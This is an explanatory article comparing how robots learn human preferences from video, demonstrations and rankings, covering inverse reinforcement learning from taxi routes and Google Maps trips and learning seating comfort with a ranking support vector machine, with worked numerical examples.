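# Learning what people want from demonstrations, videos and rankings in robotics, compared with inverse reinforcement learning

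## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Reward learning is the branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot works out what people want from what they do or choose, and represents this as a numerical score. An engineer can also write the score by hand, but this is hard even for simple chores. In folding a T-shirt, for example, a score for making the shirt small also rewards crumpling it into a tight ball, and a score for lining up the edges gives little guidance while the shirt is still a heap. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car joining a motorway. A score for matching the speed of the traffic leaves out the gaps in front and behind, and balancing speed against those gaps takes further tuning.

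People can supply the score for the T-shirt in at least three ways:

- Film them folding, and fit a function that ranks the tidy shirts at the end of each video above the crumpled ones at the start. This is utility learning from video.
- Record the folding as a sequence of situations and actions, and infer a score under which that sequence was a good one to choose. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).
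- Show people two results, ask which is better, and fit a score to their answers. This is preference-based reward learning.

Each method produces a function that assigns numbers to states or behaviour. These functions are not interchangeable, because the methods make different assumptions about how rational people are, what shape their preferences have and whose preferences the numbers represent.

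### Why learn a score and not the movements

The more direct way to teach a robot is imitation, which means recording the movements and reproducing them. The obstacle is the correspondence problem, which *Hand2Robot* (Akash, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes as translating an observed behaviour into actions that achieve corresponding effects with a different body. The robots in that study have a gripper with two parallel jaws. Human hands pinch, wrap, push and hold things sideways, and each of these grasps needs its own rule for where the jaws should close. With six such rules, 32 of 36 replayed movements worked on unfamiliar objects, compared with no more than 16 when a single rule covered all grasps.

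Some human motion has no robot counterpart because the hands start outside the robot's reach, and some, such as a pause before touching the object, is not worth copying. The robot's camera also records a different scene from the one a person sees. Video shows how a hand moves but not how firmly it squeezes, so Akash and colleagues add an armband that measures muscle activity. Ordinary footage also lacks action labels a robot could execute, such as arm joint commands or instructions to open and close a gripper, as Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*.

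A score over states of the world avoids much of this, since a neatly folded shirt looks the same whoever folded it. Manning's *Utility landscape*, a textbook chapter built around a clothes-folding robot, presents a utility function as a way to avoid both imitation and the correspondence problem. Arora and Doshi, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, add that a score transfers better than a set of movements when the environment changes. For example, the recorded movements may fail on a more slippery table, but the goal is still a folded shirt.

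The correspondence problem still arises, though, in reaching the goal rather than in learning it. A robot that has only a score must find movements of its own that raise it, by planning or by trial and error. Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, observe that goals and plans often carry over between robots but do not determine a physical motion. For example, a hand with a different number of fingers may need a different grasp to lift the same cup.

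Copying can also work. The American company Sunday trains its household robot, Memo, on the movements of volunteers who wear a sensor glove. According to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026), the glove has almost the same structure and sensor layout as the robot's hand, which largely removes the correspondence problem. 周 (2026) reported in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that in the autumn of 2026 Memo folded 1,860 garments in 20 homes it had never been in, and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. Plain human video has also become more useful. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents a training recipe that nearly doubles a robot's performance in settings that only the human data covers, provided the robot's earlier training was diverse enough.

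A robot can now fold laundry well without any explicit score for a folded shirt, so the case for learning a score must depend on what it adds. A score describes the goal separately from how the robot reaches it, applies to folds that nobody demonstrated, and lets an engineer say which of two results is better.

### States, actions and rewards

Most of the methods describe behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting over time. Arora and Doshi define an MDP by a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the T-shirt, a state is the current shape and position of the cloth and the robot's arms. An action might be grasping the left sleeve and folding it inward. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so the model can account for a sleeve slipping. R gives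 each step a number.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action. Following it produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1, given for the action that completes the fold. A robot that finishes with its third action earns 0.9² = 0.81, and one that needs six actions earns 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the discount alone makes the quicker fold better.

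Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a Markov decision process (MDP) whose reward is missing and a set of demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone doing the task. It then searches for the reward that best explains the demonstrations. Many rewards usually fit, including one that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes all behaviour equally good.

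A reward of this kind is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, object that people care about order. Most people folding a T-shirt or sweater, for example, fold in both sleeves before folding it in half from top to bottom. An engineer can include the history in the state so that the reward reflects this order, but this makes the state larger. Xie and colleagues also borrow an example in which an agent must reach a goal without first touching a bad state. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, the bad state needs a reward below −0.16 if a certain transition has probability 0.1, and below −0.48 if the probability is 0.3. The same preference therefore requires different rewards in different environments. They use "utility" only for a score that can depend on the order of states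 and so carry over from one environment to another.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function gives each state, choice or outcome a number, which is higher when a person prefers it. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Dark, Beyond Deep*, write this as U(a) > U(b) when the person prefers a to b. They add that the person need not be calculating anything, because an observer can construct the function from choices alone. A reward is assigned to a single step, whereas a utility can be assigned to an outcome, such as a finished shirt, or to a whole trajectory. The return is one possible utility function for trajectories.

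A utility is ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters. For example, a crumpled shirt could have utility 0, a half-folded one 1 and a folded one 2. Replacing the 2 with 100 doesn't change the order, so both sets of numbers represent the same ordinal utility.

The two sets of numbers can lead to different choices when there is risk. A fast technique might leave the shirt folded half the time and crumpled the other half, while a slow technique always leaves it half-folded. With the first set of numbers, both techniques have an expected utility of 1. With the second, the fast technique has an expected utility of 50 and the slow one still has 1. To choose between them, a robot needs cardinal utility, which specifies how large the differences between outcomes are as well as their order.

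The philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that the zero point and unit of a cardinal scale are arbitrary, so u can become au + b for any positive a, but the ratios between differences stay fixed. Temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit works the same way. An MDP needs numbers of this kind because it adds up rewards and averages over chance. A ranking of video frames directly supplies only an order, and how much more a method can recover depends on its further assumptions.

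### Noisily rational choice

People do not always pick what they like best. They get distracted or misjudge, and when two options are close they may pick either. The usual way to allow for this is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann) choice rule. The probability of choosing option c from a set C is

P(c) = exp(β·u(c)) / Σ exp(β·u(c′)), summing over every c′ in C.

Suppose a person chooses between a neat fold, with utility 1, and a sloppy one, with utility 0. If β is 1, the person picks the neat fold with probability e/(e + 1), or about 73%. This probability is 50% at β = 0 and about 95% at β = 3, and it approaches 100% as β grows. With two options, the rule is called the Bradley–Terry model.

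A robot uses the rule in reverse, to infer what people value from what they choose. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely: people value neat folds at 1 and sloppy ones at 0, or the reverse. After one person picks the neat fold, the first hypothesis has a probability of 73%. A second independent choice of the neat fold raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same method covers comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and a person's decision to switch the robot off.

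The choice set, meaning the options the person is assumed to have chosen among, varies from case to case. It is explicit in a comparison, where the person saw two folds, but implicit in a demonstration, where researchers usually assume the person chose among every trajectory they could have produced. Jeon and colleagues warn that this assumption is risky, because nobody observes an implicit set and a wrong guess about it can lead to a wrong reward.

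*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) retraces an argument for the exponential in the Boltzmann model that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce. Suppose the odds of choosing a over b depend only on the difference between their utilities, regardless of the other options. The odds of a over b, times the odds of b over c, must equal the odds of a over c. The odds therefore multiply when the utility differences add, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials.

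The rule's weak point is its assumption that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. Adding a second sloppy fold that nobody could tell from the first lowers the predicted chance of the neat one from 73% to 58%. With ten indistinguishable sloppy folds, it falls to 21%, although nothing a person would care about has changed. Pitis accepts that the assumption fails for similar options, and proposes it as a standard for designing agents, not as a finding about people. The problem matters most for demonstrations, where the implicit set of options contains many trajectories that differ by only a few millimetres.

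Jeon and colleagues derive the rule for a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount, with a lower β for a larger shortfall. This average stays the same over time, so the rule does not describe someone who is still learning to fold and improves with each shirt. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly.

### Three meanings of "utility"

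So far "utility" has meant a description of choices. Economists also use the word for a person's welfare, meaning how good something is for them, and Broome thinks using one word for both has done real damage. Someone who leaves their shirts in a heap every night reveals a higher utility for heaps in the descriptive sense, but that doesn't show that the heap is good for them.

Choices under risk can be used to put a person's utility on a cardinal scale, but nothing in those choices makes the scale a measure of welfare. Broome cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 remark that one could replace the scale with its square and say that the person maximises the expected value of the square root. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour, and the original scale is simply more convenient for describing choices under risk.

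Utilitarianism, in Broome's formulation, is the ethical theory that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of individuals' wellbeing. Calculating that sum requires a measure of wellbeing that is comparable between people, which a choice model fitted to one person does not provide.

The word "utilitarian" can mislead readers of the robotics literature. Shukla, a member of computer-vision scientist Song-Chun Zhu's research group, worked with colleagues to build a robot that folds T-shirts. *Learning Human Utility from Video Demonstrations for Deductive Planning in Robotics* (Shukla, He and colleagues, 2017) calls the score the robot learns "utilitarian value", meaning a value given by a utility function. The calculation does not include anyone's welfare. The group's survey, *Dark, Beyond Deep*, traces how economics took the term "utility" from moral philosophy and concludes that it is "now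 devoid of its original meaning".

Zhu and colleagues also call utility theory positive, meaning that it explains what people do, not what they should do. That is fair while a computer only observes people. Once a robot acts to maximise the utility function, it uses that description as a goal. This looks harmless for T-shirts, but it is harder to defend where people choose badly by their own standards or disagree with each other.

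### Five questions to put to each method

Two methods can share an equation and still assume very different things about the people behind the data. Five questions bring the differences out:

1. What does the robot observe? It may have video without actions, full trajectories, or only answers to "which is better?"
2. What is the choice set? The person may have seen every option, or the engineer may have had to guess what the alternatives were.
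3. How rational does the method take the person to be? Some methods treat every choice as optimal, and others allow for error through β or some other model of noise.
4. What form does the utility function have? It may be ordinal or cardinal, Markovian or dependent on history, a weighted sum of features that an engineer picked or a neural network.
5. Whose utility is it? The numbers may stand for one demonstrator, for an average over many people who never met, or partly for the engineer who decided which videos to include.

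## Inverse reinforcement learning from taxi routes

In 2000, the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as finding which rewards would make a given policy optimal. Eight years later, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University adapted IRL to Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose choices are not always optimal, and roboticists still use their method. In the taxi Markov decision process (MDP), each state is a road segment, each action is a turn at an intersection, and the trip ends at the destination, after which there are no more negative rewards.

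### When a reward fits the behaviour

Suppose a driver at a junction always takes the main road, although a side street leads just as directly to the destination. Any reward that scores the main road at least as high as the side street makes this choice optimal. Scores of −2 for the main road and −5 for the side street would work, and so would −2 and −2.01.

On a larger map, each turn also affects which roads the driver can reach later. The condition in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) therefore compares values. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards if the driver carries on as observed. The observed action a* is optimal if, in every state s and for every other action a,

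Σ T(s′ | s, a*)·V(s′) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a)·V(s′), summing over every next state s′.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the same condition in terms of the reward alone. If r lists the rewards of all the states and P* holds the transition probabilities under the observed actions, then V = r + γP*V, so V = (I − γP*)⁻¹r. With Pₐ for the transition probabilities under another action a, the condition becomes

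(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a.

A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition because it makes the left side zero. Any constant reward also meets it. For example, with a reward of 1 in every state and γ = 0.9, every state has a value of 10, so no turn is better than another.

Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. From the rewards that fit, they choose one that makes the observed actions beat the next-best alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty that pushes most states' rewards to zero. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker tested this method on a 16-by-16 grid, supplying the complete optimal policy. The best action under the recovered reward matched that policy in 94% of the squares. If the penalty is too heavy, however, the recovered reward is again zero everywhere.

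The condition also requires flawless demonstrators. If two drivers with the same destination leave a junction by different roads, both can be right only if the roads are equally good. With enough such disagreements, few rewards other than a constant one satisfy the condition. The same happens when one demonstrator switches between conflicting subgoals.

### Matching what the driver does on average

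Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for a policy that earns as much as the demonstrator's under the demonstrator's own reward, whatever that reward may be. This is a weaker goal than finding the true reward.

They assume that the reward is linear, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists features that an engineer has chosen and w gives each feature a weight. For a car, the features might include whether it has just hit something and whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals that it collects on average:

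μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The expected return is then w·μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return under every w. A robot can therefore match a driver's return without identifying the correct weights. Leaving discounting aside, suppose the driver's and the robot's trips both average 5 miles and 2 turns. With weights of −1 per mile and −3 per turn, both score −11. With weights of −2 per mile and −1 per turn, both score −12.

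Approximate matching is enough for approximate equality. If the two sets of feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, and w has length at most 1, the returns differ by at most ε. The algorithm closes the gap as follows:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
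3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

The result may be a mixture of policies, from which the robot picks one at random at the start of each trip. The number of demonstrations that guarantees success depends on the number of features and not on the size of the map.

Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never find the driver's actual reward. It is also designed only to equal the driver, so a robot that matches a driver's averages will take needless detours too. Shukla and colleagues' shirt-folding robot instead learns from the order of states and does not have to match any totals.

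### The maximum-entropy model

Matching averages still leaves open which routes to take. If drivers average two turns per trip, a robot could match that by always taking two-turn routes, or by taking a route with no turns half the time and one with four turns the other half. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over the routes as evenly as the averages allow. This avoids adding preferences that aren't needed to match the averages.

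Write P(ζ) for the probability of route ζ, f(ζ) for its feature counts and f̃ for the average counts in the data. The problem is to maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = f̃ and Σ P(ζ) = 1. Giving the first constraint a vector of multipliers w and the second a multiplier λ, and setting the derivative with respect to P(ζ) to zero, yields

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0.

So log P(ζ) equals w·f(ζ) plus a constant, which means that

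P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ′)) over all routes ζ′.

This is the noisily rational choice rule, with whole routes as the options. The multipliers are the reward weights. There is no separate β because doubling it would have the same effect as doubling every weight.

The remaining step is to find the weights that make the recorded routes most probable. Their average log probability is w·f̃ − log Z(w). The derivative of log Z(w) is Σ P(ζ)f(ζ), the average counts that the model predicts, so

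gradient = f̃ − Σ P(ζ)f(ζ) = observed counts − expected counts.

If drivers make fewer turns than the model predicts, the weight on turns goes down. When the likelihood is at its maximum, the model's expected counts equal the drivers' counts, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

In one example, two routes lead to a station. Route A is 6 miles long with 1 turn, and route B is 4 miles long with 5 turns. Eight of ten recorded trips used route A.

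1. The observed averages are 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 miles and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 turns.
2. With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of 50%, so it predicts 5 miles and 3 turns.
3. The gradient is (5.6 − 5, 1.8 − 3) = (0.6, −1.2). A step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 0.06 per mile and −0.12 per turn.
4. Route A now scores 0.06 × 6 − 0.12 × 1 = 0.24, and route B scores 0.06 × 4 − 0.12 × 5 = −0.36. The probability of A rises from 50% to about 65%.

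Further steps bring A to 80%, with weights of about 0.14 per mile and −0.28 per turn. Weights of 0 and −0.35 also give 80%, as do −0.1 and −0.4. The drivers could therefore like extra miles, dislike them or not care. Choices between these two routes cannot show which, so the researcher needs trips that offer other trade-offs.

A city has too many routes to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected counts in two passes. The first pass works backwards from the destination and adds up, for each road segment, the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue. These sums give the probability of each turn. The second pass uses those probabilities to work forwards from the origin and compute the expected number of visits to each segment.

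### The Pittsburgh taxis

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They worked out which roads each cab had used, divided the records into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403.

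The reward had 22 features, which measured the miles driven on each type of road, at each speed level and on each number of lanes, and counted each kind of turn. The same weights applied to every destination, so trips across the city could all be used to estimate them.

The researchers gave each model the start and end of a test trip and compared its predicted route with the one the driver took. One baseline chose the fastest route based on road speeds. Maximum margin planning learned a reward under which recorded routes scored higher than the alternatives by a margin. An action-based model treated each turn as a separate, noisily rational choice and judged it by the best route that could follow.

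| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, likeliest route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning costs. The maximum-entropy model matched about one percentage point more of the distance than the best alternative, a small but statistically significant gain. Its advantage was larger in assigning probabilities, where it gave a typical recorded route nearly three times the probability that the action-based model did.

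The two models assign different probabilities when routes fork. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first turn. The action-based model splits the probability at the first junction, so the route on its own gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, since equally good routes should be equally likely, and their maximum-entropy model gives each a third. That is sensible if the routes are really different, but if the two that share a turn differ only in which side of a block they pass, the 50–25–25 split is arguably closer to how people choose. In that case the maximum-entropy model has the same problem with near-duplicates as noisily rational choice.

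Because the model gives probabilities, it can also infer where a driver is going. A cab heading west is probably not going to the eastern suburbs, since that would be a very inefficient start. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), the same four researchers used the taxi data to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination.

### From one city to Google Maps

The taxi study involved the largest IRL problem its authors knew of. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) later used a road network of about 200 million states and 110 million training trips. Its largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including one for nearly every road segment, and took 1.4 years of GPU time to train.

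The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It predicted 42.8% of driving routes exactly, and the learned reward raised this to 49.6%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in a set of test cities, the share predicted exactly rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

The method that produced these results, receding horizon inverse planning, treats drivers as noisily rational for a limited number of steps, called the horizon, and assumes that they follow the single best route after that. It becomes the maximum-entropy model when the horizon is unlimited, the action-based model when it is one step, and maximum margin planning when it is zero. A horizon of ten steps worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way, considering many routes nearby and approximating the rest.

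The choice of horizon made little difference to accuracy. In nine test cities, with the same detailed reward model, maximum entropy predicted 50.1% of driving routes exactly and the new method predicted 50.3%. With a simple linear reward, maximum entropy predicted 45.2%, so the amount of detail the reward could express mattered more than which of the two methods the researchers used to fit it.

Some of that detail has nothing to do with preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which improves the directions by cancelling the error but doesn't mean that drivers like going through the gate.

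The trips also came from people using the app's navigation. *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning* (2026) notes that users tend to follow the top recommendation, so their routes are biased evidence of what they prefer. A reward fitted to such trips partly reproduces the app's earlier advice.

Barnes and colleagues learned a reward instead of a policy because a policy needs a separate set of turns for every destination. The reward needs only one number for each transition between roads, and the company can compute these numbers in advance and pass them to a fast route-search program.

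### What a learned route reward means

In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) show that, under certain assumptions, maximum-entropy IRL on a road network is equivalent to recursive logit, a standard route-choice model that transport researchers derived from economics. Economists use such models to estimate, for example, how much money people would pay to save an hour. A good fit to the observed routes isn't enough to justify that kind of estimate. A driver who avoids a toll road may dislike the toll, have a school run to make or not know the road exists. The GPS may also have missed a segment. A flexible reward function can predict the route without distinguishing between these explanations.

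Tran and colleagues find good evidence that the methods work on large networks and with incomplete records. They cite a study of Shanghai taxis by Zhao and Liang in which a learned reward predicted routes to destinations absent from the training data. There is much less evidence on how well the rewards predict routes in another city, or after a government introduces a toll. Those tests would show whether a reward captures stable preferences or only summarizes local habits. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) also objects that most learned route models don't attempt to describe each road's perceived cost to the driver.

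Maximum-entropy IRL is now a textbook method in robotics. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) covers it alongside maximum-margin approaches. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses it to learn rewards in a robot-arm task, with simulated demonstrators who follow the noisily rational rule.

The closest successor to the taxi research is work on off-road robots. *TravSUITE* (2026) uses a form of IRL that accounts for uncertainty to estimate which terrain a robot can cross. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026) trains a related method on 1,130 km of driven GPS tracks from 299 sites. On a real ground robot, the method produced routes within 5.5% of the length of a human baseline. Training treats ground that people drove over as good and leaves all other ground unlabelled rather than marking it as bad. This is a cautious way to handle an unknown choice set, since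 a driver who never crossed a field may not have considered it.

A large set of recorded trips contains little information about any one person. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) therefore adapts a robot's routes to an individual by asking that person to choose between trajectories, instead of using such a dataset.

### The need for a transition model

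All of these IRL methods require the researcher to know what would have happened if the driver had acted differently, which demonstrations alone don't show. Ng and Russell's condition contains the transition probabilities of the actions the driver did not take. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to find the best policy for each new set of weights, and the maximum-entropy model needs Z(w), a sum that includes routes nobody drove.

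A road map makes it easy to predict where an action leads, because a left turn leads to the same street every time. Nothing comparable exists for a T-shirt, where a tug on one sleeve can crease the cloth in countless ways. The alternative is to run the current policy in a simulator or on the robot, record what happens and average the feature counts. This can be slow because, as Barnes and colleagues point out, most IRL algorithms solve a full reinforcement learning problem at every gradient step.

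The simple formula for P(ζ) is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply it by the transition probabilities. This approximation assumes that randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for driving on streets but less so for handling slippery cloth.

### The taxi study and the five questions

1. **What does the robot observe?** It has full trajectories, reconstructed from GPS, and a map that shows where every turn leads.
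2. **What is the choice set?** In principle it is every route to the destination. To save computing time, Ziebart and colleagues used a smaller class of "reasonably good paths". No record shows which routes the drivers had in mind.
3. **How rational are people?** Ng and Russell require optimal behaviour. The maximum-entropy model allows mistakes, but it assumes that costly ones are exponentially rarer and that one level of noise fits all drivers and trips, an assumption that evidence on human error calls into question.
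4. **What form does the utility function have?** It is a Markovian reward, a weighted sum of 22 features. It is cardinal, because differences between scores determine the odds of each route. The features leave out the time of day and the weather, so the reward cannot represent a driver who avoids a road only at rush hour.
5. **Whose utility is it?** The study describes it as the taxi drivers' "collective utility function", a single set of weights for 25 people. They were professionals, and some of their passengers may have asked for a particular route. The engineers also shaped the result when they chose the features and decided which trips to discard.

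## Learning comfort from where people choose to sit

When a person walks into a meeting room and sits down, a camera can record both the seat they chose and the seats they left empty. A researcher can learn from this single choice without modelling where each action leads. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires such a model, which is hard to supply outside a road map. *Inferring Forces and Learning Human Utilities From Videos* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016), from Song-Chun Zhu's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes a system that learns from seating choices. Earlier programs recognised chairs by checking whether a sitting body would fit the shape. The new system also estimates how a seat would press on the body, and learns how much that matters compared with facing the right way and having a short walk.

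Zhu and colleagues define human utility in the welfare sense, as pleasure and satisfaction, and cite the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham. However, their data consist of people's choices, with no reports of how comfortable anyone felt. The group's later survey sets the welfare sense aside.

### From a room to a list of numbers

The system describes a person in a particular pose at a particular place in a room, called a configuration G, in five steps:

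1. A depth camera scans the room. The researchers convert the scan into a closed surface with a definite inside and outside, so that the simulation can tell when a body is touching a chair.
2. A Kinect, Microsoft's body-tracking camera, records people sitting as stick figures. A clustering algorithm reduces these to seven average poses, and the researchers turn each one into a solid body with 14 parts, including the head, hips and lower arms.
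3. The program places a body in the room and lets it settle under gravity. It uses the finite element method, which divides the body into small tetrahedra and calculates how they deform. Once the body is at rest, the program adds up the contact forces on each part. It also calculates a pressure by dividing each total by the number of contact points.
4. The program measures distances and angles between the person and the objects in the room, and between the objects themselves. The researchers label the objects by hand, for example as a door or a desk with a monitor.
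5. A route planner finds the cost of walking to the seat from a starting point such as the door.

The measurements from steps 3 to 5 form the feature vector φ(G).

The physics simulation leaves out much of what people mean by comfort. The furniture is rigid, so a cushion and a wooden block of the same shape produce the same forces. The body is a single elastic material with no bones or muscles, so the simulation cannot detect a strained neck. The seven bodies are also averages, but a chair that suits a tall person may leave a short person's feet off the floor.

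### Ranking the chosen seat above imagined ones

The researchers assume that the seat a person took was close to the best available. To learn from this, they also need seats the person turned down, which they generate with a program. For each room, it tries all seven poses at random positions and angles, which gives more than 4,000 configurations. They remove the ones that closely resemble what the person did and treat the rest as worse.

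The score is a weighted sum of the features, R(G) = ω · φ(G). If G* is the observed configuration and G₁, …, Gₙ are the imagined ones, the weights ω should satisfy as many of these inequalities as possible:

ω · φ(G*) > ω · φ(Gᵢ) for i = 1, …, n.

Zhu and colleagues sometimes describe the observed choice as having the lowest cost, which amounts to the same thing with the sign reversed. Finding the weights that satisfy the most inequalities is computationally intractable in general, so they solve an easier problem. They minimise

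½ ω · ω + λ Σ ξᵢ²

subject to ω · φ(G*) − ω · φ(Gᵢ) > 1 − ξᵢ² and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

The observed seat now has to beat the others by a margin of 1. Where it doesn't, the slack ξᵢ² makes up the shortfall, and λ sets the penalty for using it. The margin also discourages the all-zero solution that causes trouble in IRL, because zero weights make every seat tie, so the margin is never met.

This method is a ranking support vector machine, which Joachims developed to rank web pages (*Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, 2002). An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes of points with the widest possible gap. Joachims showed that ranking reduces to the same problem if each point is the difference between two feature vectors, here φ(G*) − φ(Gᵢ).

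### An example with two features

Suppose a person enters a classroom and sits in a chair. The only features are comfort and view of the blackboard, and the program has generated three alternatives.

| Option | Comfort | View | Score if both weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (chosen) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Sofa | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Stool | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Floor | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Let c be the weight on comfort and v the weight on the view.

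1. The chair beats the sofa if 3c + 3v > 4c + v, which simplifies to 2v > c.
2. It beats the stool if 3c + 3v > c + 4v, or 2c > v.
3. Comfort can therefore count for anything between half as much as the view and twice as much. Any such weights also put the chair above the floor.
4. Requiring a margin of 1 changes the first two conditions to 2v − c ≥ 1 and 2c − v ≥ 1. Adding them gives c + v ≥ 2.
5. The smallest weights that meet this condition, measured by c² + v², are c = 1 and v = 1. They satisfy both conditions in step 4, so they are the solution.

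The person's choice shows only that the ratio of the weights is between a half and two. The weights are equal because the algorithm is designed to keep them small. The gap between the chair and the sofa is one point because the researchers chose that margin. In the maximum-entropy model, by contrast, a difference in scores predicts how often people will choose each option.

Deleting the floor from the comparison leaves the weights unchanged, because the chair outscores it by 4 and a margin of 1 would be enough. The same is true of any absurd configuration that loses by a wide margin, however many the program generates. The weights depend on the configurations that score close to the chosen seat or above it. The researchers delete the configurations most similar to the observed one, so where they set the similarity threshold can affect the result.

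Suppose we add a recliner with a comfort of 4 and a view of 3. It is at least as good as the chair in both respects, but the person still chose the chair. For the chair to score 1 higher than the recliner, c would have to be −1 or lower, but the sofa and the stool together require c to be at least 1, so no weights satisfy all the constraints. With λ = 3, the best solution is still c = 1 and v = 1, and the recliner is treated as an exception with a shortfall of 2.

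### What the system learned about sitting

In the recordings, force acted on the hips in almost every case. The upper legs and lower arms also tended to bear fairly large forces, while the feet often touched something but carried little weight. Zhu and colleagues trained three versions of the score and used each to find the best configurations in the room where they had trained it:

- With forces and pressures alone, the top results were physically stable, but some were lying on a desk or upside down.
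- Adding the spatial features removed those poses, along with ones that faced away from the monitor.
- Adding the path cost removed poses that required a very different walk from the demonstrator's, and gave the most natural results.

The lying poses may be right about comfort, since a desk may support a body quite evenly. People in offices avoid lying on desks largely because of what colleagues would think. The spatial features can rule out these poses because they record how people position themselves around furniture, which reflects manners and the task at hand as well as comfort. The upside-down poses, however, look like a failure of the physics model, which treats the body as uniform elastic material and so doesn't favor keeping the head up.

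The demonstrator had sat in an armchair facing a desk with a monitor, so the system favoured seats that supported the arms and gave a low score to one chair that had no arms. The person may have wanted armrests, or just a seat in front of the monitor, where the chair happened to have arms. Recordings of the same person choosing seats in differently furnished rooms could separate the two explanations.

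The system also produced sitting poses for rooms it was not trained on, including cluttered rooms and some very different from the training rooms. For these harder rooms, the researchers used forces and path cost but left out the spatial features, which had helped most in removing strange poses in the first test. The results therefore support the idea that simulated forces generalize to new furniture, but they do not show that the full score does.

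For the evaluation, four people ranked the system's highest-scoring poses, and the researchers plotted their rankings against the system's. This is a weak test because it shows whether people agree with how the system ranks poses it has already selected, not whether the system can predict where someone will sit. The taxi researchers, by comparison, checked their predictions against trips they had kept out of training.

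The researchers also say the system learns "comfort intervals", meaning acceptable ranges of force on each part of the body. A weighted sum of raw forces can't represent a range, because a positive weight means more force is always better. The system's histograms of the forces on each body part come closer to representing one. But they show the forces people experienced in the seats they chose, and a person may choose a hard seat because it is near the door.

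### The link to maximum-margin IRL

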